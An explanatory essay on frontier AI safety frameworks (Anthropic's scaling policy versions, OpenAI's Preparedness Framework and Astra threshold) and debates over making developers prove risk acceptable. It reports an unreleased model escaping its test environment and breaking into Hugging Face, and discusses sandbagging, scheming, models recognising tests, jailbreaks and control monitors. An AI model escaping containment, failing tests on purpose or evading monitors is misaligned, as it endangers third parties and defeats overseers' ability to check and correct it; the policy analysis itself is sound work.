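Nobody can test this directly, because that would require volunteers to release a weapon. Evaluators can ask novices to do comparable laboratory work on a harmless organism, with and without the model, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert advise novices over Slack as a future model might, then use the transcripts to find the hardest steps and write automated questions about them. The cheapest tests simply ask the model about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is much easier than advising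 on a real weapon, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model could give such advice. Evaluators also have to try hard to get the model's best performance, using better prompts, extra tools or further training, because an attacker may do the same.

A commitment needs a safety margin because a model keeps improving between tests. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would test again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and would design its tests to leave a sixfold buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at 6 units of effective compute and the tests trigger a warning at 1. A model just below 1 would pass, but the next test would come before it reached 4, so the developer would get the warning before the ability appeared.

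The safeguards must protect against both misuse by users and theft of the model's weights. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Good filters cannot make up for poor security, since anyone who has the weights can undo the model's refusal training. For the same reason, a developer could not publish the weights of a model that had crossed this tripwire.

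If the developer cannot provide these protections, it must not deploy or even store the model. In practice it would have to slow down earlier, when warning signs appeared. METR allowed for an exception if rivals were pressing ahead and the developer had tried every other way to prevent the danger. A developer that used the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

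### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The company promised, in the words of its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. At that time, an AI Safety Level (ASL) meant both a class of models and the safeguards for that class. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate autonomously. Security at ASL-3 had to be strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense.

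After a year, Anthropic listed where it had not followed the policy exactly. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. That problem was harder to fix than a late test. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

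In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to refer only to groups of safeguards. Separate "Capability Thresholds" determined when a model needed those safeguards, so one dangerous ability could require one kind of protection without moving the whole model into a new class. The threshold for autonomous replication became a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because the company no longer thought this level of autonomy justified ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

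The most important change in version 2.0 was that Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under version 1.0, evaluations were specified in advance, and a model that did not trigger them stayed in the lower tier. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early. The change put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but it also meant that outsiders could no longer compare a model's scores with a list written before anyone had seen the model.

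Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy at the same time. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much further training would improve a model, and extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. It stopped prescribing detailed ASL-3 controls and instead described the results they should achieve. Models for general access still had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards. Sufficiently trusted users could have lighter filters combined with access controls and monitoring. New Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports would set out the evidence for each decision.

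Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the AI research threshold in two: the lower is full automation of entry-level research, and the upper is a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations before it developed models at the current level, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

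Version 2.2, which followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, narrowed the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards on many requests, than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable, but the company changed what its safeguards had to withstand just before it had to have them in place, and it did not need approval from any outside body to do so.

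### Activating ASL-3

Because Anthropic had doubts about Opus 4, it could not make the affirmative case that version 2.0 required, which was enough to trigger ASL-3. The company did not have to delay the release, because it had been preparing the safeguards for months.

In October 2024, Anthropic outlined four layers of deployment safeguards. Access controls would match the protections to the user, so a vetted customer with a legitimate need could have some restrictions relaxed. Real-time classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to spot dangerous content, could stop an answer partway through. After a conversation, a cheap model would scan it and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. If someone found a jailbreak, staff would quickly patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers on the new attack.

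The security plans called for requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, banning unapproved software on employees' machines, and planting decoy files made to look like model weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so the limit gives defenders more time to notice a theft.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and later described what it had achieved. He is not neutral, since he is married to the company's president and led the rewrite that replaced this version of the policy. But his account is more critical than a company's usual description of its own work.

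Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required results. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that outside companies offering Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a shared public goal and a senior official whose job was to pursue it. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort.

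Karnofsky considers the effect on security more mixed. The policy led the company to expand its security work, but it also made staff focus on the weights and the limits on outgoing data, perhaps drawing attention away from duller measures that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 should stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the limits on outgoing data.

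Karnofsky thinks the policy worked badly for the next level. Staff understood that level to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. The distant goal created little of the urgency that ASL-3 had. It also created pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the next threshold, because finding that they had could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt this pressure, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

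This complicates the designers' third argument. A trigger can get a company to build safeguards that are difficult but possible, but if the safeguards look impossible, the company has a reason to doubt the trigger instead. Anthropic responded in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, by no longer promising to meet such standards alone.

### How the company frameworks differ

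Other developers adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including thorough testing and commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The policies differ more in what they require once a model crosses a threshold.

| Framework | Tiers | Example of a trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
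| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Separate capability or usage thresholds; ASLs describe only current safeguards | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3; stricter standards are recommendations to the industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025; under revision since August 2026) | High and Critical | Critical for hacking: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | High requires safeguards before release; Critical requires them during development too |
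| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Three each for hacking, weapons and loss of control | Tier 2 for weapons: meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | No deployment unless OpenAI judges the residual risk acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (first version, 2024; since revised) | Critical Capability Levels | A weapons capability similar to Karnofsky's tripwire | Security and deployment measures chosen case by case; further work on hold, or extra precautions, if they are not ready |

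Google DeepMind's first version is the loosest of these. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the company described a range of safeguards without saying which capabilities would require which safeguards, and planned to connect them later. That version identified the capabilities that would call for a response but left most of the response to the company's discretion.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction. Its original framework, from December 2023, scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after safeguards. Only a model that scored medium or below could go on sale, and only one that scored high or below could be developed further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the top two levels as capability thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk"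 one if a rival had released something similar.

Part of this change is in vocabulary, since the old scores took safeguards into account and the new levels do not. But the old scores, though crude, put a ceiling on the risk that remained after safeguards. The new standard, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards specified no level of assurance, and that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment.

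OpenAI wrote its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. It is meant to satisfy California and European Union law, while the Preparedness Framework continues to set the company's own approach. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more from it. OpenAI and Anthropic had thus both come to accept much of the burden of proof about capability.

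### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI had to apply its top tier in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to read its written reasoning and interrupt dangerous actions.

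These precautions delayed OpenAI's work, increased its computing needs and limited what users could do. OpenAI halted about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new monitoring system, which aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most powerful hacking tools, and it acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this would stop some businesses and agencies from using them to find their own weaknesses.

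OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The trigger had worked as its designers intended, in that doubt alone set it off and the company changed what it was doing. But OpenAI also decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

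A capability threshold can miss a dangerous model, as an earlier incident had shown. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not classed that model as Critical, a label it first gave to Astra. No one was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's report of a briefing by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that it was using for customers at the time, but not in its own laboratory, and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

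This is a problem for any rule that applies safeguards only at release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since extended monitoring to all internal uses in which models have tools, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the risks people prepare for may not be the ones that matter most. He thought some safeguards, such as strong security, would help against unforeseen dangers, but he did not think if-then commitments suited harms that build up through many small incidents.

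### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments had asked for more than capability triggers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the text, which Karnofsky reproduces, they committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. They would continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy it at all.

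The promise was voluntary, and each company would judge for itself whether it had kept it. Companies were to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but did not need anyone's approval. OpenAI (2025), reporting on its progress just before the Paris summit, pointed to the Preparedness Framework it had published five months before Seoul. The text of the promise described limits on risk, while the leading companies' frameworks mostly described levels of capability.

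### How much risk may remain

The main objection to if-then commitments is that a trigger defines when a developer must act but not how much risk may remain afterwards. In his own example, Karnofsky suggests a number for the "if", a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds, but for the "then" he requires only that attackers "reliably fail" to get help.

Two developers could both truthfully say that they had responded to the same capability trigger by installing a filter that stops nearly everything, yet provide very different levels of protection. Suppose an attacker tries 200 differently worded requests, each with an independent chance of getting past the filter. If the filter stops 99 per cent of them, the attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If it stops 99.99 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and real attempts are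 not independent, because a trick that works once will often work again.

The designers did not claim that their policies would make the remaining risk acceptable. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the policies' intellectual content, estimated in 2023 that very good policies might cut the risk from AI tenfold, which would reduce a 10 per cent risk to 1 per cent. He also thought it fair to complain that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of human extinction was not behaving responsibly.

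Defenders can reply that a safeguard can be worth requiring without an estimate of the probability of harm, as biosafety levels show. A standard can name the attackers that safeguards must stop, and a red team can play those attackers and try to get through. Whether the safeguards stop them is easier to check than a claim about the chance of a pandemic. Waiting for reliable risk estimates would also leave companies with no rule while their models improved.

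This is a good argument for starting with capability thresholds, but it does not settle who decides what the safeguards must achieve. A failed red-team attack shows only that this team did not break the safeguards in the time it had. And if the developer chooses which attackers the safeguards must stop, it can lower the standard by removing some, as Anthropic did with insiders in May 2025. Its reasons may have been sound, but without a stated limit on risk, outsiders could not tell whether the standard was still strict enough.

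The companies have moved part of the way towards such a limit. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI prepares Safeguards Reports, which an internal group uses to assess the residual risk. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement might no longer hold. This framework classes an incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses, but it sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be, so it does not amount to a risk threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

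## The view that developers must show risk is acceptable

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in November 2026 under a standard it had written, and it could decide for itself when the model met that standard. Supporters of affirmative safety want to take both decisions away from the developer. A regulator would set a limit on risk, and a developer could go ahead only after showing that its risk was below that limit.

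Akash Wasil (2023) made an early case for this view in the forum post *Reframing the burden of proof*. He had heard people say that a company should be allowed to deploy a model as long as METR found nothing wrong with it. Under that rule, evaluators have to find the danger, and the model is treated as safe if they don't. Wasil wanted the company to supply evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it. He gave three reasons: the possible harm is far larger than the benefit of having AI a few years sooner, evaluators may never learn to detect every danger, and developers will have more money, expertise and access than the people who check them.

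Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, joined Wasil later that year in criticising the first scaling policies. Miotti (2023) objects in *Taking control* that these policies presume a model is safe until evaluators show otherwise. That criticism became somewhat weaker in October 2024, when Anthropic began requiring itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, though Anthropic still judged that case itself.

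### The proposal

Wasil developed the idea in 2024 with Joshua Clymer, David Krueger, Emily Dardaman, Simeon Campos and Evan Murphy. They would apply it to general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten whole societies, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain or by escaping human control. They would exempt smaller and lower-impact systems. The regulator would set a limit for each category of risk it chose, and their examples of these categories extend well beyond weapons.

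| Illustrative limit | Harms from AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | A major security threat from biological weapons or from hacking; another serious threat to national security; widespread loss of human control |
| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens security or democracy; a widespread, significant rise in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power or an unexpected economic shock, without adequate preparation |

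A regulator that adopted such a table would still have to say what each probability refers to. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, and developers released 500 models over a decade, the combined chance of a disaster could reach about 1 in 200. If the limit applied to the whole industry over that decade, each model's share would be 1 in 50 million. The regulator would also need a standard of proof, because a developer's best estimate can be below the limit while the top of its plausible range is far above it.

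The technical evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training. Behavioural evidence is stronger when testers use many varied inputs and try hard to provoke bad results. Wasil and colleagues also suggest "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice trains a model on a task by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to produce answers the novice likes. Developers need to know this because they increasingly train models on work that human trainers cannot fully judge.

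Evidence from inside the model is meant to reveal problems that its behaviour cannot. Suppose a developer has 100 models that respond identically to a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number of them have learned to ignore instructions when nobody seems to be watching. To pass the test, the developer must identify these by examining the models' internals. Evidence from training would go further by providing mathematical guarantees that a method of building models can only produce safe ones. Wasil and colleagues accept that no such method can yet produce powerful AI and that one might cost more than current methods, so governments might have to require it above some level of capability.

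The developer would also have to show that it is a competent organisation. It would need security strong enough to protect the model's weights, and an emergency plan that includes alerting officials and shutting a model down. As an example of how to assess safety culture, Wasil and colleagues point to the international teams that visit nuclear plants, watch people work, interview staff and examine past decisions. A developer could therefore fail because of its habits even if its model performed well in every test.

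The proposal says little about what happens after a failure. Wasil and colleagues would like a regulator to enforce a principle from a voluntary US framework, that development and deployment should stop safely until the developer can manage the risk. They do not describe deadlines or appeals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing the duty in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need the regulator's approval to proceed. *Certified Safe* (2024) also supports seriously considering approval before release, but lists several measures that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

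There is good reason to require developers to show that risk is acceptable before they train a model, even though most product rules apply at the point of sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's own staff can misuse a model, that the model may act against the company's wishes while the company uses it internally, and that thieves can steal it from storage. The breach at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

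### The developer knows most

Wasil's point about resources assumes that developers can produce evidence about their models more cheaply and accurately than anyone else, and that the burden should fall on whoever can produce the evidence most cheaply. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and add that governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, applies the idea to lawsuits. It argues that injured people cannot prove a company was negligent when only the company has access to the evidence about design and testing.

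The first premise is true of the model but not of every other factor that determines risk. An intelligence agency knows more than any AI company about who is trying to make a weapon and how far they have got. Developers also misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. A government could also demand access to the evidence while keeping the burden of proof itself. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors to work on site from the start of development, examining a model's internals and retraining it.

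The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is stronger if it rests on incentives. When a regulator has to prove danger, a developer benefits from not running tests that might reveal it. Requiring the developer to prove safety removes that benefit, because missing evidence then counts against the developer. Giving auditors access to the developer's test results would not have this effect on its own, since they cannot inspect results from tests that were never run.

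The same incentive has a drawback, because people who have to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* lists this worry among several doubts about the method. The Nimrod's safety case failed in this way, although the people who wrote it knew the aircraft far better than any outsider. Moving the burden to developers reduces the testing a regulator must do, but the regulator still has to be expert enough to notice what is missing.

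### Nobody can undo a catastrophe

Most companies can sell a product without asking permission, but must pay if it injures someone. This works because courts can usually compensate the victims and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. Neither reason holds for a catastrophe. Money cannot make up for mass death, and the Future of Life Institute observes that the damage could be more than any developer, deployer or insurer can absorb. If payment afterwards cannot protect people, the argument goes, the risk has to be checked beforehand.

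The Institute instead proposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could show it was careless. This would help the victims of a moderately large disaster but do less to prevent the worst ones, because a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets.

Irreversibility is a good reason to check in advance, but only for some of the harms on Wasil and colleagues' list. A government can, for example, correct a discriminatory hiring system and compensate the applicants who were rejected. The argument also concerns when to check and how cautious to be. It makes a wrong approval much worse than a wrong refusal, but it does not by itself determine which side should produce the evidence.

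Delay can do permanent harm too. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, notes that about 0.7 per cent of people die each year, or about 56 million. If, for illustration, a new generation of AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 5.6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 1,400, so reducing the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would not be enough.

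Supporters of the stricter limit can respond by doubting that AI would save so many lives so soon. They can also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, as Wasil does implicitly when he compares permanent destruction with a delay of years or decades. Or they can reject the calculation altogether and argue that a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. These are all respectable positions, but each needs more support than the observation that extinction is permanent.

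### Finding nothing proves little

A clean test result is reassuring only if the test would probably have found a problem. Suppose specialists think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and suppose their tests never flag a safe model. If the tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 2 per cent. If they catch only 30 per cent, the chance is still about 15 per cent.

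Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to fear that the true figure is low. Tests are spot checks, and a model that doesn't show an ability in one setting may show it in a slightly different one, or after someone improves it. A sufficiently advanced model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models could sometimes do so in 2024. If dangerous models can pass, a rule that allows every model to go ahead unless auditors find a problem will allow some of them.

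This is sound as a criticism of the auditors' rule, but developers have to rely on many of the same tests. Changing who bears the burden keeps a model whose safety is in doubt in the laboratory, but it does not improve the tests. Anthropic has said that once a model may be able to fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer can no longer make a simple argument that it lacks dangerous abilities. The developer then needs other evidence, such as the tests of internal workings that Wasil and colleagues propose, and that evidence is the hardest to get.

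### Whoever profits should pay

If a company earns money by exposing others to a risk, it seems fair that it should also pay to control that risk, including the testing needed to show that the risk is acceptable. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report, holds that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It quotes advocacy groups that object to leaving underfunded agencies or the people harmed to prove the harm.

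Who should fairly pay for safety testing is a separate question from who should bear the burden of proof. A government could charge developers a fee, run the tests itself and allow any model that it could not show to be dangerous. Having developers pay for the tests can also corrupt the evidence. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns of a conflict of interest if developers choose their own safety auditors. It proposes requiring them to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer has money at stake in assessing the risk accurately. That incentive weakens, however, once the possible damage exceeds what the insurer could pay.

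The argument also does not cover developers that make no profit. A university that published the weights of a dangerous model would endanger people as much as a company would. The argument is best understood as a reason to make developers fund the evidence, once other arguments have shown that somebody must produce it.

### Other industries already do it

Wasil, Miotti and Bengio all appeal to precedent. They argue that society requires the operators of other hazardous technologies to show that they are safe enough, that advanced AI is at least as hazardous, and that similar cases should be treated alike. The first premise is broadly true, although supporters sometimes misstate the details. Miotti, for example, describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cancer objective as a 0.1 per cent chance of increasing the risk to people living near a nuclear plant. The objective actually limits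 the added risk to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk they already face.

The bigger difficulty is that those industries usually had a way to produce the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a warning that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. The precedents show that people accept the principle as fair in other fields, but not that AI developers could comply with it now.

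### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

If nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, a rule that requires proof bans the model. Supporters of the rule concede that nobody yet knows how. Wasil wrote in 2023 that researchers had no concrete answer yet about what evidence would be enough, and Miotti admits that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". A regulator unwilling to enforce the ban might also accept a pretence of proof, either thousands of pages that only a large company could afford to write or proof of some narrow property that has little to do with catastrophe.

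Supporters reply that they are asking for evidence, not mathematical proof. A drug company does not prove that a medicine is harmless, and every limit in Wasil and colleagues' table is above zero. Weak models would also pass easily. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) begins its list of safety arguments with total inability to cause a catastrophe. If experts try hard to get a model to give useful help with a weapon and it fails at even the easy steps, its developer has little more to show about that danger.

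A burden of proof can fit within a capability-tiered standard, because the evidence a developer must provide grows with what its model can do. Bengio and colleagues think this scaling also makes the burden politically acceptable to people who disagree about how capable AI will become. METR hoped the same would be true of if-then commitments.

If developers must show that risk is acceptable, the regulator has to say how much evidence is enough. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares AI audits with tests on a metal bar. Engineers know what load and temperature the bar must withstand, so it either passes or fails. Audits of AI models look for known faults without any such specification. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still asks how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Without a specification,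 officials applying the same law could accept every case or reject every case, depending on how cautious they are.

Developers can argue that a model is incapable of serious harm for most models, but not for the ones that most worry supporters of the requirement. For example, OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for hacking, so it has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold and that the model will not misuse its own abilities.

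Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tried to estimate how hard that would be for a still stronger system, one that outperforms the best human experts at essentially all intellectual work. He considers a "high-assurance" safety case, which might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25 per cent. In January 2025, he thought a company that built such a system within the next four years would have less than a 20 per cent chance of making this case.

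The first obstacle Greenblatt sees is security, because the company would have to protect the model's weights against the most capable states, even when they try their hardest. The second is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models all turned out well, which he thinks only about 15 per cent likely, he might put the chance of scheming at 3 per cent. To get from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the company would need further evidence that favoured safety by about 13 to 1. That evidence might come from "control", which means restricting and monitoring a model so closely that it could do little damage even if it were scheming. He gives a 40 per cent chance that the company could not get a tenfold improvement from control without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive.

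These are one researcher's guesses, and later research may have changed some of them. But his target is 250 times laxer than the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for loss of control. He also distinguishes between the chance that a system is safe and the chance that anyone could become confident of its safety, a difference optimists can overlook. The first may well be 80 per cent even if the second is lower. A perfectly safe model could therefore fail the standard because its developer has no way to show that it is safe.

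At a limit near 1 in 100,000, the burden would therefore in effect ban the strongest models until methods improved, while leaving weaker ones on the market. A regulator could avoid this by raising the limit. Greenblatt considers a case for 5 per cent risk more feasible, though still difficult within a few years. But an official would probably not be willing to tell the public that a 1 in 20 chance of extinction is acceptable.

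### Whether careful developers would suffer first

A strict rule could also hold back the developers that the public would most like to see in the lead. The danger is clear if the rule is voluntary, since a company that adopts it alone will stop while its rivals continue. Greenblatt argues that a company notably more responsible than the others should often not pause alone, because it could use its more powerful models to reduce the risk from the others. Wasil and colleagues avoid the problem of voluntary adoption by relying on a regulator, which can bind every developer in its jurisdiction.

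A binding law can still penalise a company for testing honestly. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One spends an extra month on testing and finds a way around its filters, and the other does not look. The first company's safety case contains a serious weakness, while the second's appears clean. A regulator that relies only on what companies submit will approve the second model, even though it is just as dangerous as the first.

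A regulator could remove the advantage of not testing by running the same tests on both models and treating a missing test as a failed one. Bengio and colleagues would also have governments commission independent evaluations and hold developers liable for safety claims that later prove false. These measures answer the objection within one country if its regulator is capable. They don't affect developers abroad, so how much a country gives up by passing a strict law depends on how close foreign rivals are in capability.

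Anthropic accepts much of the burden of proof in its own policy but has not proposed that the law impose it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the company's draft federal bill, the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge to block it on the ground that it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The government would have to prove that risk, and if the evidence was inconclusive, the model would not be blocked.

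### Those who accept a halt

Recent supporters of the developer's burden of proof disagree about whether it should halt development of the strongest AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects development to continue. States would set the limits, developers would show that they meet them, and companies would release models in phases and compete to produce the best safety cases.

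Others openly call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 scientists including Geoffrey Hinton joined public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon in backing a statement that calls for one. Under their proposal, governments would not lift the ban before there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, which more than 71,000 people have signed.

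In a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. It is both a prohibition and a safety requirement, because a prohibition that ends when developers show that they can proceed safely is the same as a burden of proof that nobody can yet meet. The demand for public support goes further, because a developer could satisfy every scientist and still not get permission.

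The idea is popular in surveys that its supporters have published. Hardin reports that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a later statement of principles, reports 69 per cent in favour of a similar prohibition and 9 per cent against. Both questions describe a halt that ends when scientists agree, so the answers do not show how long a halt people would tolerate.

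*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restrictions on AI training that could last decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, presented the plan in 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about four times the upper limit.

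The plan would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, matching a run just above today's upper limit would take only about 1.2 × 10²² operations four years from now, which is close to the level that requires no approval. They dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limits last.

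Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would acquire powers that they could abuse. They accept this because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A reader who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, or who expects researchers to learn to control such systems within a few years, has much less reason to accept a halt of that length.

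The proposal leaves open the exact conditions for ending the halt. Its suggested conditions include a research field with years of success in aligning AI with human aims, agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a single development project under global monitoring. No company could meet these conditions alone, however good its safety case, because most concern what other developers and governments do.

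## The view that no developer can carry the burden alone

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that a single company could not be responsible for a risk that depends on several companies. It had previously promised safeguards that would keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

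Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

This argument is about long pauses that rivals ignore. It is not a reason to drop a safeguard that takes a company little time, and Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built.

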